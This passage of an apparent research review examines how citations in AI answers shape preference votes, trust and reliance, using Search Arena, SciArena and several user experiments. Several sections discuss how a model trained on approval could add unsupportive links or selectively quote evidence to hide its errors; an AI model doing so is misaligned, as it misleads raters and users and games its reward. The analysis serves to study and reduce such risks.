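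Even this large experiment could have missed a small citation effect. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 520 people saw source icons alone and about 520 saw a plain answer. With groups of this size and a correction for the many comparisons, an effect must reach about 0.18 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the effect Li and Aral found. Warren and colleagues also combine right and wrong answers when they compare the displays, so their published comparisons don't give *a* and *b* separately.

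Their participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources, as in the study of political questions. Neither study found a significant effect, while the two experiments that did find one let people click a link or see its address. This fits the idea that citations reassure people by giving them a way to check, but the evidence is weak because the studies also differed in size, questions and rating scales.

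*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also combined sources with right and wrong answers and found that the effect of sources depended on whether the answer was correct.

Three of these experiments compared good citations with links that led to unrelated pages or did not open. None tested the failure that audits find most often, which is a working link to a page that is on the right subject but does not support the claim. This failure should be harder to notice, because the page's address and title do not reveal it.

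## What votes between cited answers reward

Preference votes between complete answers make the effect of citations harder to isolate than experiments that change only the citations, because competing answers also differ in length, wording and quality. But developers train models on these votes, and the answers come from real systems, so they include the on-topic but unsupportive links that the experiments left out. The two main analyses of such votes seem to disagree, since answers with more citations won more often among visitors to a public website but less often among researchers.

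### The Bradley-Terry model with features

Both analyses build on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of many pairwise contests into a score for each contestant. WebGPT's reward model used the same formula to score single answers. A leaderboard instead gives each AI system one score, s, for all its answers. To find out what else goes with winning, analysts add a term for some feature of the two answers:

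P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βz))

Here z is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, for example how many more citations, and it is negative if A has fewer. The weight β measures how strongly this difference is associated with winning. A computer finds the scores and weights that make the recorded votes most probable. The model can include several features at once, each with its own weight.

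Analysts usually normalize the differences so leads in words and citations are on comparable scales. One unit of z is then roughly a typical gap between two answers, not one extra citation. If two systems are equally strong, the weight is 0.27, and A leads by one unit, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^−0.27), or about 57%. If A would win 80% of the time without that lead, the lead raises its chance only to about 84%.

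Because each system has its own score, a system that is better overall and also cites more does not by itself create a citation weight. The weight depends on whether a system does better than usual when it cites more than usual. Answer quality can still be confused with citation count, because when a search turns up a lot of useful material, the same system may both write a better answer and cite more pages.

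### Votes by the public

*Search Arena* collected 12,652 votes between March 18 and May 8, 2025, on 13 AI models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Visitors asked their own questions and saw two anonymous answers side by side, with clickable links. They could vote for either answer, call a tie, or reject both. The platform randomly showed citations in either the provider's own format or a standard one, and the format did not significantly affect the votes.

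The number of citations did go with winning, and so did length:

| One-unit lead in | Weight | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Answer length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |

The citation weight was largest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as debugging. The kind of source mattered less than the number of citations. With citation count held constant, links to technology sites, community blogs and social media had small positive weights of 0.06 to 0.07, while links to Wikipedia had a weight of −0.07. Judging from the rejected answers, the Wikipedia weight may be negative because some of its articles are too broad for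 the question and others are too old for questions about current events.

The last two rows of the table come from a smaller sample because each claim had to be compared with its source. The research team drew about 100 conversations from each of eight types of question and downloaded the cited pages, over 20,000 documents for 780 conversations. They left out samples whose pages they could not retrieve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into pairs of a claim and a link, read the linked page, and labeled each pair "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". Human experts checked some of the labels. The team used the number of pairs with each label as features in the Bradley-Terry model. Contradicting citations had no significant positive or negative weight.

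The team concludes that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but the estimates are less precise than this suggests. The paper plots the confidence intervals without giving their values, though the sample size gives a rough lower limit on their width. If a unit is one standard deviation and each conversation contributes one vote, the standard error of a weight is at least 2/√780, or about 0.07. The 95% interval around the weight for irrelevant citations is then no narrower than 0.13 to 0.41. This weight is therefore fairly certain to be positive, but it may not be close to the weight for supporting citations, because the votes would also fit a supporting weight about twice as large. The null result for contradicting citations is similarly weak, because the analysis could have missed a modest penalty.

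The labels also make the comparison less clear. The instructions reserved "irrelevant" for claims completely unrelated to the page and offered no label for a page on the right subject that lacks the claim. Yet the pairs labeled "irrelevant" that the team examined included tangential sources, invented connections and claims that differed only subtly from the page. If Gemini put many borderline cases in the wrong group, the two weights would look more alike than they are.

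### What else the citation weight could reflect

*Search Arena* describes its analysis as purely correlational. But in the platform's announcement, *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, King, Miroyan and Wu write that simply having more citations makes a model more likely to win, even if users don't click the links. The votes alone can't establish that the citations cause the wins.

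Longer answers contain more claims and therefore tend to have more citations, and the weights for length and citations seem to come from separate fits. If the leads in length and citations have a correlation of ρ, the weight that citations would keep after a control for length is roughly

(0.209 − 0.334ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

Citations would keep a weight of about 0.12 if the correlation were 0.3, and a weight of zero if it were 0.63. The team fit a model with length, citation count and source types together, but did not report the new weights. They used the model to adjust the systems' scores, which moved closer together.

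The result for irrelevant citations has the same problem. Each pair consists of a claim and a link, so an answer with more irrelevant pairs also contains more claims. Voters may have liked the extra claims, some of which were probably true, and ignored the links.

Better searching is another possible cause. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests when set to use more search material and 57.6% at the ordinary setting. At the higher setting it also cited more sources and wrote longer answers. In a separate test, people compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in ordinary chat, with citations turned off by the platform. Neither version was significantly ahead across all 544 votes, but people preferred the version with search for factual lookups. Searching can apparently improve an answer in ways that people notice without seeing a link.

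Other factors can outweigh the number of citations. Models that reason step by step before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that do not, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages, but they generally did better in the votes.

### Votes by researchers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied two sets of votes on AI answers to scientific questions. The SciArena set has 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models, judged by 102 researchers. The ResearchQA set has 169 comparisons between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level training. Judges in both sets had access to the cited sources. Ties were left out.

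The statistical model extends Bradley-Terry by letting some effects vary between groups. In the SciArena analysis, for example, the effect of citations could differ by subject or by the pair of systems being compared. The published figures are averages over these groups.

The analysis separates two things that a simple count mixes together. Citation count is the number of citations in the answer, including repeats. Citation diversity measures how evenly they are spread over different sources, using the formula for entropy:

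diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. Take three answers with eight citations each. If the answer cites eight sources once each, its diversity is 3. If it cites four sources twice each, its diversity is 2. If it cites one source five times and three others once, its diversity is about 1.5.

The results are changes in the chance of winning, in percentage points, for a lead of one standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets:

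| Lead in | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Citation count | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

On the same scale, the public's citation weight of 0.209 adds about 5 points in an even contest. In SciArena, the age of the cited work made no significant difference.

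A mismatched reference is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Judges can notice this without opening a source, so the penalty shows that they read the references with some care, but not that they checked whether the sources support the answer. Hou and colleagues did not measure support in either dataset, so their results can't show whether experts reward it.

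The ResearchQA figures need particular caution. They cover only one pair of systems, so the analysis has no separate score for each system. If judges preferred one system for its general quality, and it also wrote longer answers or cited a wider range of sources, the analysis would attribute some of that preference to those features. The intervals are also wide, and the one for citation count barely excludes zero.

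### Why the two results differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the contrast between the two studies, but they also differ in their questions, systems and methods, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of expertise. A researcher may see a string of four references after a vague sentence as padding, while a visitor to a public website may see it as thoroughness. When three experts judged 100 of the *Search Arena* contests, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Experts and visitors therefore often choose differently, though some disagreement is natural because only the visitor knew why they had asked.

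Visitors in both groups could click the citations and expand a list of references, so access to the sources explains less than it seems to. Whether they used that access could matter, but neither analysis includes it.

Hou and colleagues controlled for length and content, which probably explains part of the gap. Controlling for length could shrink the public's citation weight to zero, but it would make the weight negative only if length and citations were very closely correlated. Otherwise, something else would have to explain why extra citations counted against an answer in SciArena.

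A better explanation is that systems got their sources differently in the two studies. In *Search Arena*, each system ran its own search, so more citations could reflect more research. In SciArena, both systems received the same documents, so extra citations show only that a system attached more references to the same material. This is a weaker reason to prefer its answer.

The two studies also seem to have counted different things. Search Arena counted cited sources, while Hou and colleagues counted citations with diversity held constant. Their negative figure therefore mostly describes answers that cite more without a matching gain in variety. Adding a new source normally raises both measures. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both would lose about 2 points in SciArena (1.8 − 3.5) and gain about 5 in ResearchQA (11.7 − 6.5). The researchers' votes therefore conflict less with the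 public's than the opposite signs suggest.

The differences in searching and counting make it likely that voters in both groups respond to a broad range of sources, and that repeating citations does not win experts' votes. Search Arena's votes and answers are public, so an analysis with separate terms for length, source diversity and repeated citations could test this.

### What a reward model could learn from each

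For a reward model, it matters less whether citations caused the votes, because the model learns whatever predicts the votes, even if it didn't cause them. Hou and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, whose citation preferences differed from people's in their tests. Suppose citations were associated with winning in Search Arena only because good searches produced both better answers and more links. A reward model could still learn to give higher scores to answers with more links, and a system trained on those scores could add links without searching any better.

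*Search Arena* proposes using its votes to train reward models, possibly along with objective measures. On their own, the votes barely favor supporting citations over irrelevant ones. At the estimated weights, an answer with a one-unit lead in supporting citations would beat one with a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations only 50.3% of the time. The votes also have little connection with accuracy on simple facts. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o mini with search answered 91.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search answered 90.6%, but GPT-4o mini won 29% of its contests in the votes and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 67%.

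A reward model trained on SciArena's votes could instead learn to score answers higher when they draw on several sources and lower when they repeat citations. That would discourage adding more reference marks, the crudest way to raise approval, but not spreading citations across several real papers that don't support the claims, because the measured features don't distinguish such an answer from a sound one. ResearchQA's votes could add a preference for reference lists that match the text, but a list can match the text even when the sources don't support the claims. ResearchQA also has only 169 comparisons, too few to train a reward model on their own.

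Because experts take shortcuts too, Hou and colleagues recommend that developers give raters explicit criteria for citations and tools that show them the key passages of a source, much as GopherCite did with its quotations. Many projects don't tell raters how to weigh citations, on the assumption that experts know best and that the reward model will learn their standards.

### Do leaderboards adjust for citations?

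The best-known public leaderboards belong to Arena, the company that runs Search Arena. They adjust for some features of style, but not for the number of citations. The adjustment uses the formula above with a term for each of those features, so each system's score estimates how it would do if both answers were equal in them.

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original chatbot leaderboard, introduced this "style control" in August 2024. It covers length, headings, bold text and lists. Style control has been the default on Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method on a smaller scale. RSI Arena excludes answers with web search from its own ratings, partly because citations change their style.

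On August 26, 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that response style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that the search leaderboard would use the plain Bradley-Terry model by default while the company studied those effects. As of October 26, 2026, Arena had not announced a control for citation count in the changelog. Adding one is technically feasible, since Arena added two other terms to the search fit in May 2026. One corrects for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a system has when a system from the same company wrote earlier parts of the conversation.

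Adjusting for citations could change the ranking noticeably. Leaderboard points rescale the scores so that a system with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. On this scale, the citation weight of 0.209 equals about 36 points per unit. On February 25, 2026, only 22 points separated second place from seventh on the *Search Arena* leaderboard. If the 2025 weight still held, a system that usually led its rivals by two thirds of a unit would gain about 24 points from its citations, which is more than that gap.

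But adjusting for citation count could also be unfair. If a system cites more because it has found more, treating its citations as style takes away deserved credit. The adjustment also can't separate citations that support their claims from those that don't unless it includes a term for support. And it corrects only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on those votes still has to deal with whatever preference they contain.

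In July 2026, Arena launched an optional ranking that addresses errors more directly by combining votes with the truth of the answers. Arena extracts claims that can be checked on the web, has search agents estimate the probability that each is true, and compares the averages for the two answers. This comparison gets 25% of the weight, and the votes get 75%. In the labeled search answers, about 89% of some 700,000 claims were true. Systems that did well in the votes were only slightly more likely to do well on truth, and the scores of most top systems fell as the weight on truth rose.

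The standard leaderboard still ranks by preference alone unless a visitor turns the option on. Even then, the ranking measures whether claims are true, not whether the cited pages support them, so it doesn't penalize an answer that links true claims to unrelated pages.

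## When showing evidence helps people reject wrong answers

In several experiments, displayed evidence led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. When this happens, a rise in approval can be justified, and people's votes become a better guide for training a model. The benefit depends on how people see the evidence and who selects it.

### Two effects behind one average

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. The changes researchers made to help people had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. The review separates appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can trust a system highly without noticing when it is wrong.

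Evidence can make people readier to accept any answer or better at telling right from wrong. These invented numbers show the difference:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Evidence makes people accept more of everything | 88% | 58% | 30 points |
| Evidence makes people better judges | 88% | 40% | 48 points |

Suppose 90% of the answers are right. Overall acceptance then rises from 77% to 85% if people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and to 83% if they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average trust scores, like those from Ding and colleagues and from Li and Aral, also combine right and wrong answers, so they would be similar in both cases.

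The share of correct decisions can mislead too. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, and *a* and *b* are the changes in acceptance of right and wrong answers, then

change in correct decisions = p × a − (1 − p) × b

If 90% of answers are right and people accept both right and wrong answers 8 percentage points more often, the share of appropriate decisions rises by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4 points, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the share doesn't change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a case of this kind. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the data showed no difference in how much they raised acceptance of correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

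Even the gap in percentage points is a rough measure, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. Signal detection theory offers a better one:

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

Here R and W are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and z converts a percentage into a distance from the center of a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the invented example, d′ is 0.84 without evidence, 0.97 if people accept more answers of both kinds, and 1.43 if their judgment improves.

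People could get much better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to analyze more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong.

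### Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers

The best evidence that ordinary links can help comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. They gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers had an explanation, some had three clickable sources, some had both and some had neither. These are the shares of participants who gave the same answer as the AI:

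| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The rise is not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes is significant (p = 0.002).

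Reading the sources probably explains part of the benefit. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the sources closed and 19.5% for those who had none. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may come from more careful people opening them. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer.

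Although fewer people accepted wrong answers when sources were shown, they rated those answers as better justified. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score rose from 2.81 to 3.90 for wrong answers and from 2.58 to 4.45 for right ones. The larger increase for right answers is encouraging for anyone who trains a model on such ratings. But wrong answers with sources still scored well above right answers without them, so a reward model trained on these scores would learn to score the sourced wrong answers higher.

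Kim and colleagues also found that people noticed some contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

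### A full article, three paragraphs or an explanation

The form of the evidence also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs picked by a search algorithm because their words best matched the answer, and the rest saw a language model's explanation.

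The published averages give overall acceptance, A, and overall accuracy, C, but not separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. With 30% wrong answers, the acceptance rate for those follows from

W = (0.3 + A − C) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.3 + 0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60%. The same method gives approximate figures for the other groups:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
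|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The people who saw explanations missed more than twice as many errors as those with the article, yet they trusted the AI most. Because d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is similar in all three groups, the explanations seem mainly to have made people accept more answers, right or wrong. The paragraphs made people a little more reluctant to accept any answer, but they saved time. Every group had an aid, so the study can't show how much any form of evidence improved on having none.

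These results also show why the AI's error rate matters. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have made the most correct decisions, about 92% compared with 89% for the full-article group. But it would also have accepted six wrong answers for every hundred questions, compared with fewer than three for the full-article group.

An older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), did include a group without evidence. People judged whether claims were true with no help, with retrieved passages, or with an explanation by ChatGPT:

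| | No evidence | Retrieved passages | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

The passages helped people on the claims that ChatGPT got right and did no harm on the claims it got wrong. The gain on the latter, from 49% to 54%, could easily be chance because there were only 16 people per condition. People who saw ChatGPT's wrong explanations did worse than if they had seen nothing.

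Showing where an answer's facts come from can also backfire. *HoT* (2025) tests a method in which a model highlights key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that use them. In one experiment, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to a math or reading question. With highlights, acceptance rose from 79% to 84% for right answers and from 28% to 45% for wrong ones. By these averages, the students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) fell from 1.39 to 1.14. They also decided about 15 seconds sooner. A highlight can correctly link a number to the question even when the model then uses that number wrongly.

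### Displays that point out the error

The largest improvement came from an interface that marked the errors itself. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied claims about how people use an online shop. Their citations link to the steps and results of the calculation behind a claim, not to a web page. In one experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They also rated the chatbot's overall reliability on a similar scale.

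| Average rating | No explanation | Computer code and output | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Incorrect statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Chatbot's reliability | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

One incorrect statement claimed that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the real figure was 1,844. In the citation group, both the claim and the conflicting result appeared in red, so participants could reject the statement by relying on the color. The researchers had placed all the marks correctly themselves. In normal use an AI agent would place them, and the experiment doesn't show how people respond when the agent misses an error or marks a correct claim as wrong.

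The code group is a better test of unaided evidence because it saw no red marks. Seeing code and its output raised belief in correct statements and lowered belief in incorrect ones, although about half of the group had little or no programming experience. But average belief in the incorrect statements was 0.03, which means people were on the whole undecided about them.

People shown citations were best at separating correct statements from incorrect ones, but they gave the chatbot the lowest reliability ratings, significantly lower than those from people shown code. In a companion experiment where every statement was correct, citations led to the highest reliability rating, 2.60. Approval rose when evidence confirmed an answer and fell when it exposed an error. A model trained on this kind of approval could improve its score by making fewer errors, but also by showing evidence that makes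 its errors harder to spot.

Preference votes can improve as well. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. The workers then saw the same pair again with information about each answer's sources or coverage. They chose the more reliable answer 84 times out of 300 without this information and 165 times out of 300 with it.

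This result may reflect an ordinary citation effect rather than better judgment. In two of the three versions, the better answer came with supporting passages, while the other carried a warning that it had no traceable origin or verifiable references. Someone who always prefers cited answers would have chosen the better one every time in those versions without reading a passage. No comparison group saw the pairs twice without the added information, and six of the 21 workers supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. Some workers also dismissed sources as unnecessary for questions of opinion.

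### Do the benefits carry over to long answers?

Evidence worked best when people could use it with little effort. The paragraphs and calculations appeared next to the claim, and readers had only a short text to search. Participants had to decide whether something was correct, not which answer they liked. Many of the errors were also easy to see once people looked. For example, one wrong answer placed a study in Alberta when the article was about Scotland.

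In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking under similar conditions. They gave 208 people claims with an AI verdict and two documents that opened inside the task window. Most participants read the documents, unlike in studies with links to outside pages. Participants relied on 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to this gap.

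People who rate long answers rarely work under such conditions. A page that covers the right subject but lacks the claim is also harder to catch than one that contradicts it. A single sentence can show that a page contradicts an answer, but readers may have to read the whole page to establish that a claim is missing. A few extracted paragraphs can't show this, because the claim might be elsewhere on the page.

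The experiments give some signs that length weakens the benefit. Irons and colleagues found that the aids made no difference to accuracy on short facts. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with three paragraphs, but not significantly. Responses in the Theta study had at most 180 words, and Kim and colleagues caution that people may miss contradictions in longer ones.

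*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found a similar problem with long sources. Participants could check the AI's answers against the original video. When the AI gave false but plausible answers about a long video, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking. Their confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI helped or misled them.

Careful checking takes so long that raters are unlikely to do it. Google's deep research agent gave 113 links per question, and going through them at 33 seconds per claim, the pace of the group with three paragraphs, would take about an hour. To choose between two answers, a rater would have to do the same work for the competing answer. Even a rater who finds a false claim must give one verdict on the whole answer, so the error may not change the vote.

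### When the system picks the evidence

In most of the successful experiments, the evidence was reliable. Łajewska and Balog made sure their explanations revealed the weaker answer's faults, and Law and colleagues marked the errors correctly. The sources in the study with Theta were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Training a system to win approval can instead reward it for choosing evidence that hides its errors.

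Asking for one-sided evidence doesn't always produce it. To find sources for the wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked the search engine Perplexity why each wrong answer was correct. The pages it returned still helped people reject those answers, probably because the pages' writers had no interest in defending the answers. Text that a model writes itself is easier to slant toward a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues instructed their model to justify every answer, while participants read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. For some wrong answers, the model explained what was wrong instead, so a model that followed the instruction more consistently might have misled people even more.

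A system can also mislead by choosing among genuine passages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral search finds a supportive-looking passage for 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Seeing such a passage multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 90/20 = 4.5. Now suppose the system keeps searching until it finds something that looks supportive, and succeeds for 99% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The ratio falls to about 1.24. If half of all answers are right, a reader who sees a supportive passage should be 82% confident after the neutral search but only 55% confident after the selective one. The reader may not be able to tell which search was used, because the passages can look identical and the reader never sees what the system left out.

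So selective quotation can remove most of the benefit of showing evidence even when every quotation is accurate, though some benefit remains as long as wrong answers are harder to support than right ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to cherry-picking, but might not be with longer or more complex documents. None of these experiments tested word-for-word passages chosen by a model trained to win approval, the most important case for systems like GopherCite. Raters could guard against cherry-picking by reading the text around each quotation or seeing passages from an independent search, but both take extra time.

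## How often raters and readers open the sources

Little is known about how often raters open the cited sources. Projects that collect votes on cited answers publish the answers and the votes, but almost never which sources the voters opened. The available evidence comes from the instructions projects gave their raters and from studies of ordinary readers, who may behave differently from hired raters.

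### Five acts that studies call checking

Studies count very different acts as checking a citation:

| Act | What a study can record | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over the citation | Pointer movements | The web address |
| Clicking | Clicks | Whether the page opens and what it is about |
| Staying on the page | Time until the page closes | Nothing for certain, since the page may be open but unread |
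| Finding the passage | Scrolling or searches within the page | Whether the page deals with the claim |
| Comparing the passage with the claim | A verdict on support | Whether the source supports the claim |

Only the last of these acts tests whether a source supports the answer. Hovers and clicks are the easiest to log, so they account for most published figures. For instance, Ding and colleagues' participants checked 9.77% of cited answers, but an answer counted as checked if someone's pointer crossed a citation number. In the Easterby example, a reader who hovered over the link about shopkeepers would see the local newspaper's address and probably feel reassured, although the article contradicts the answer.

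Click counts can also understate how often people check. WebGPT showed raters the quoted extracts along with each answer, so they could compare a claim with its source without clicking anything. Other people search the web themselves, which can show whether a claim is true but not whether the cited page supports it.

### What rating projects ask of raters

Some rating tasks require raters to read the source, such as judging whether it supports a claim. Most preference votes have no such requirement.

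For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues asked raters to read the references for each answer in a pair, rate how trustworthy they were, and mark how well they supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters then compared the two answers on several points, including the amount of unsupported information, and gave an overall verdict. The instructions told them to treat unsupported information as roughly the most important consideration.

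For most of the project, however, raters had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they only had to give an overall verdict. Toward the end, they also had to compare the amount of unsupported information every time, but still not claim by claim. So the raters knew that support mattered, but they could cast most votes without checking each claim.

The same project also compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. For this test, the team removed WebGPT's citations, hired new raters, and gave them very different instructions. These were short, and asked raters to look up doubtful claims with a search engine and not to click any web addresses in the question or the answers. The raters could judge whether an answer was accurate, but they had no references to check for support.

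GopherCite's raters had to judge whether the quotation on their screens supported the answer, so they didn't need to open the source page to check.

Projects with expert raters have relied more on the experts' own judgment. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of its 102 researchers an hour of training, then asked for a vote and, optionally, a written reason. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked 31 annotators for a vote and for scores on how fully each answer covered a list of about eight points. Some of these points ask whether the answer cites a particular paper, which an annotator can check in the reference list without knowing whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. The sources were available in both projects, but neither appears to have required anyone to open them.

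*Search Arena* requires the least of raters. Visitors can vote without logging in and at any point in the conversation, even before they have opened a link or finished reading.

| Project | Did raters have to check support? | What is known about their checking |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Claim by claim in about 10% of comparisons | Their marks for each claim, where they gave them |
| GopherCite | Yes, against a quotation on the screen | Their marks for each answer |
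| SciArena | Apparently not | No known record |
| ResearchQA | Apparently not | Scores for content, not support |
| Search Arena | No | No record in the published data |

Pay also affects whether checking is worth a rater's time. WebGPT and ResearchQA paid by the hour ($25 for ResearchQA), so raters lost no money by reading the sources carefully. Search Arena's visitors vote without pay and would have to check sources on their own time.

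### The missing record of clicks

None of these projects is known to have published its raters' clicks or the time they spent on sources. *Search Arena* released the conversations, the votes, the systems' reasoning and the web addresses they retrieved, but not the links that voters opened. Researchers who study ordinary web search have had click data for years. One public collection, which *Search Arena* cites, contains 18 million pairs of a search query and a page that someone clicked.

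Even votes on cited answers are scarce. Hou and colleagues searched widely for data suited to their study of scientific questions and found only SciArena and ResearchQA. Without click records, nobody can test directly whether voters who opened the sources chose differently from those who didn't. According to Search Arena's announcement, citations help a model win even if users don't click them, but nobody can test this with the published data either.

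Projects usually judge the quality of their votes by how often raters agree. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, SciArena's 82% and ResearchQA's 84%. SciArena's researchers also gave the same verdict 94% of the time when they judged a pair again at least two weeks later. But raters can be this consistent without reading any sources. Two raters who always chose the answer with more links would agree every time, and each would give the same verdict when judging a pair again.

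SciArena's votes do contain an indirect sign that experts notice support. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model, o4-mini, label citations as supporting the answer or as irrelevant or contradicting, then added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model. These are the weights, next to those from Search Arena:

| One-unit lead in | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
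| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.285 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) | 0.273 |

By these estimates, an answer with a one-unit lead in supporting citations would beat an equally strong answer with a one-unit lead in bad citations about 58% of the time in SciArena and 50.3% of the time in Search Arena. Citation support therefore seems to matter to the experts' votes and hardly at all to the public's.

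This doesn't establish that the experts opened the papers. A researcher may know from a paper's title that it can't support the claim, or may recognize the claim as wrong. An answer that misuses its sources may also be worse in other ways. *SciArena* lists "conflict with cited papers", vagueness and incoherent structure among five common faults in a sample of answers that had mostly lost or that voters had rejected. These faults could easily occur together. Still, this is the best evidence so far that some voters penalize citations that don't support the answer.

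### What ordinary readers do

There is more data on readers than on raters, but it is only a proxy for how raters behave. Readers want an answer and can stop once one seems good enough, whereas paid raters have been asked to judge the answer and may have their work reviewed.

The largest changes in clicking come from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a randomized field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, but did not make users more satisfied. Another study it cites estimates that the summaries cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

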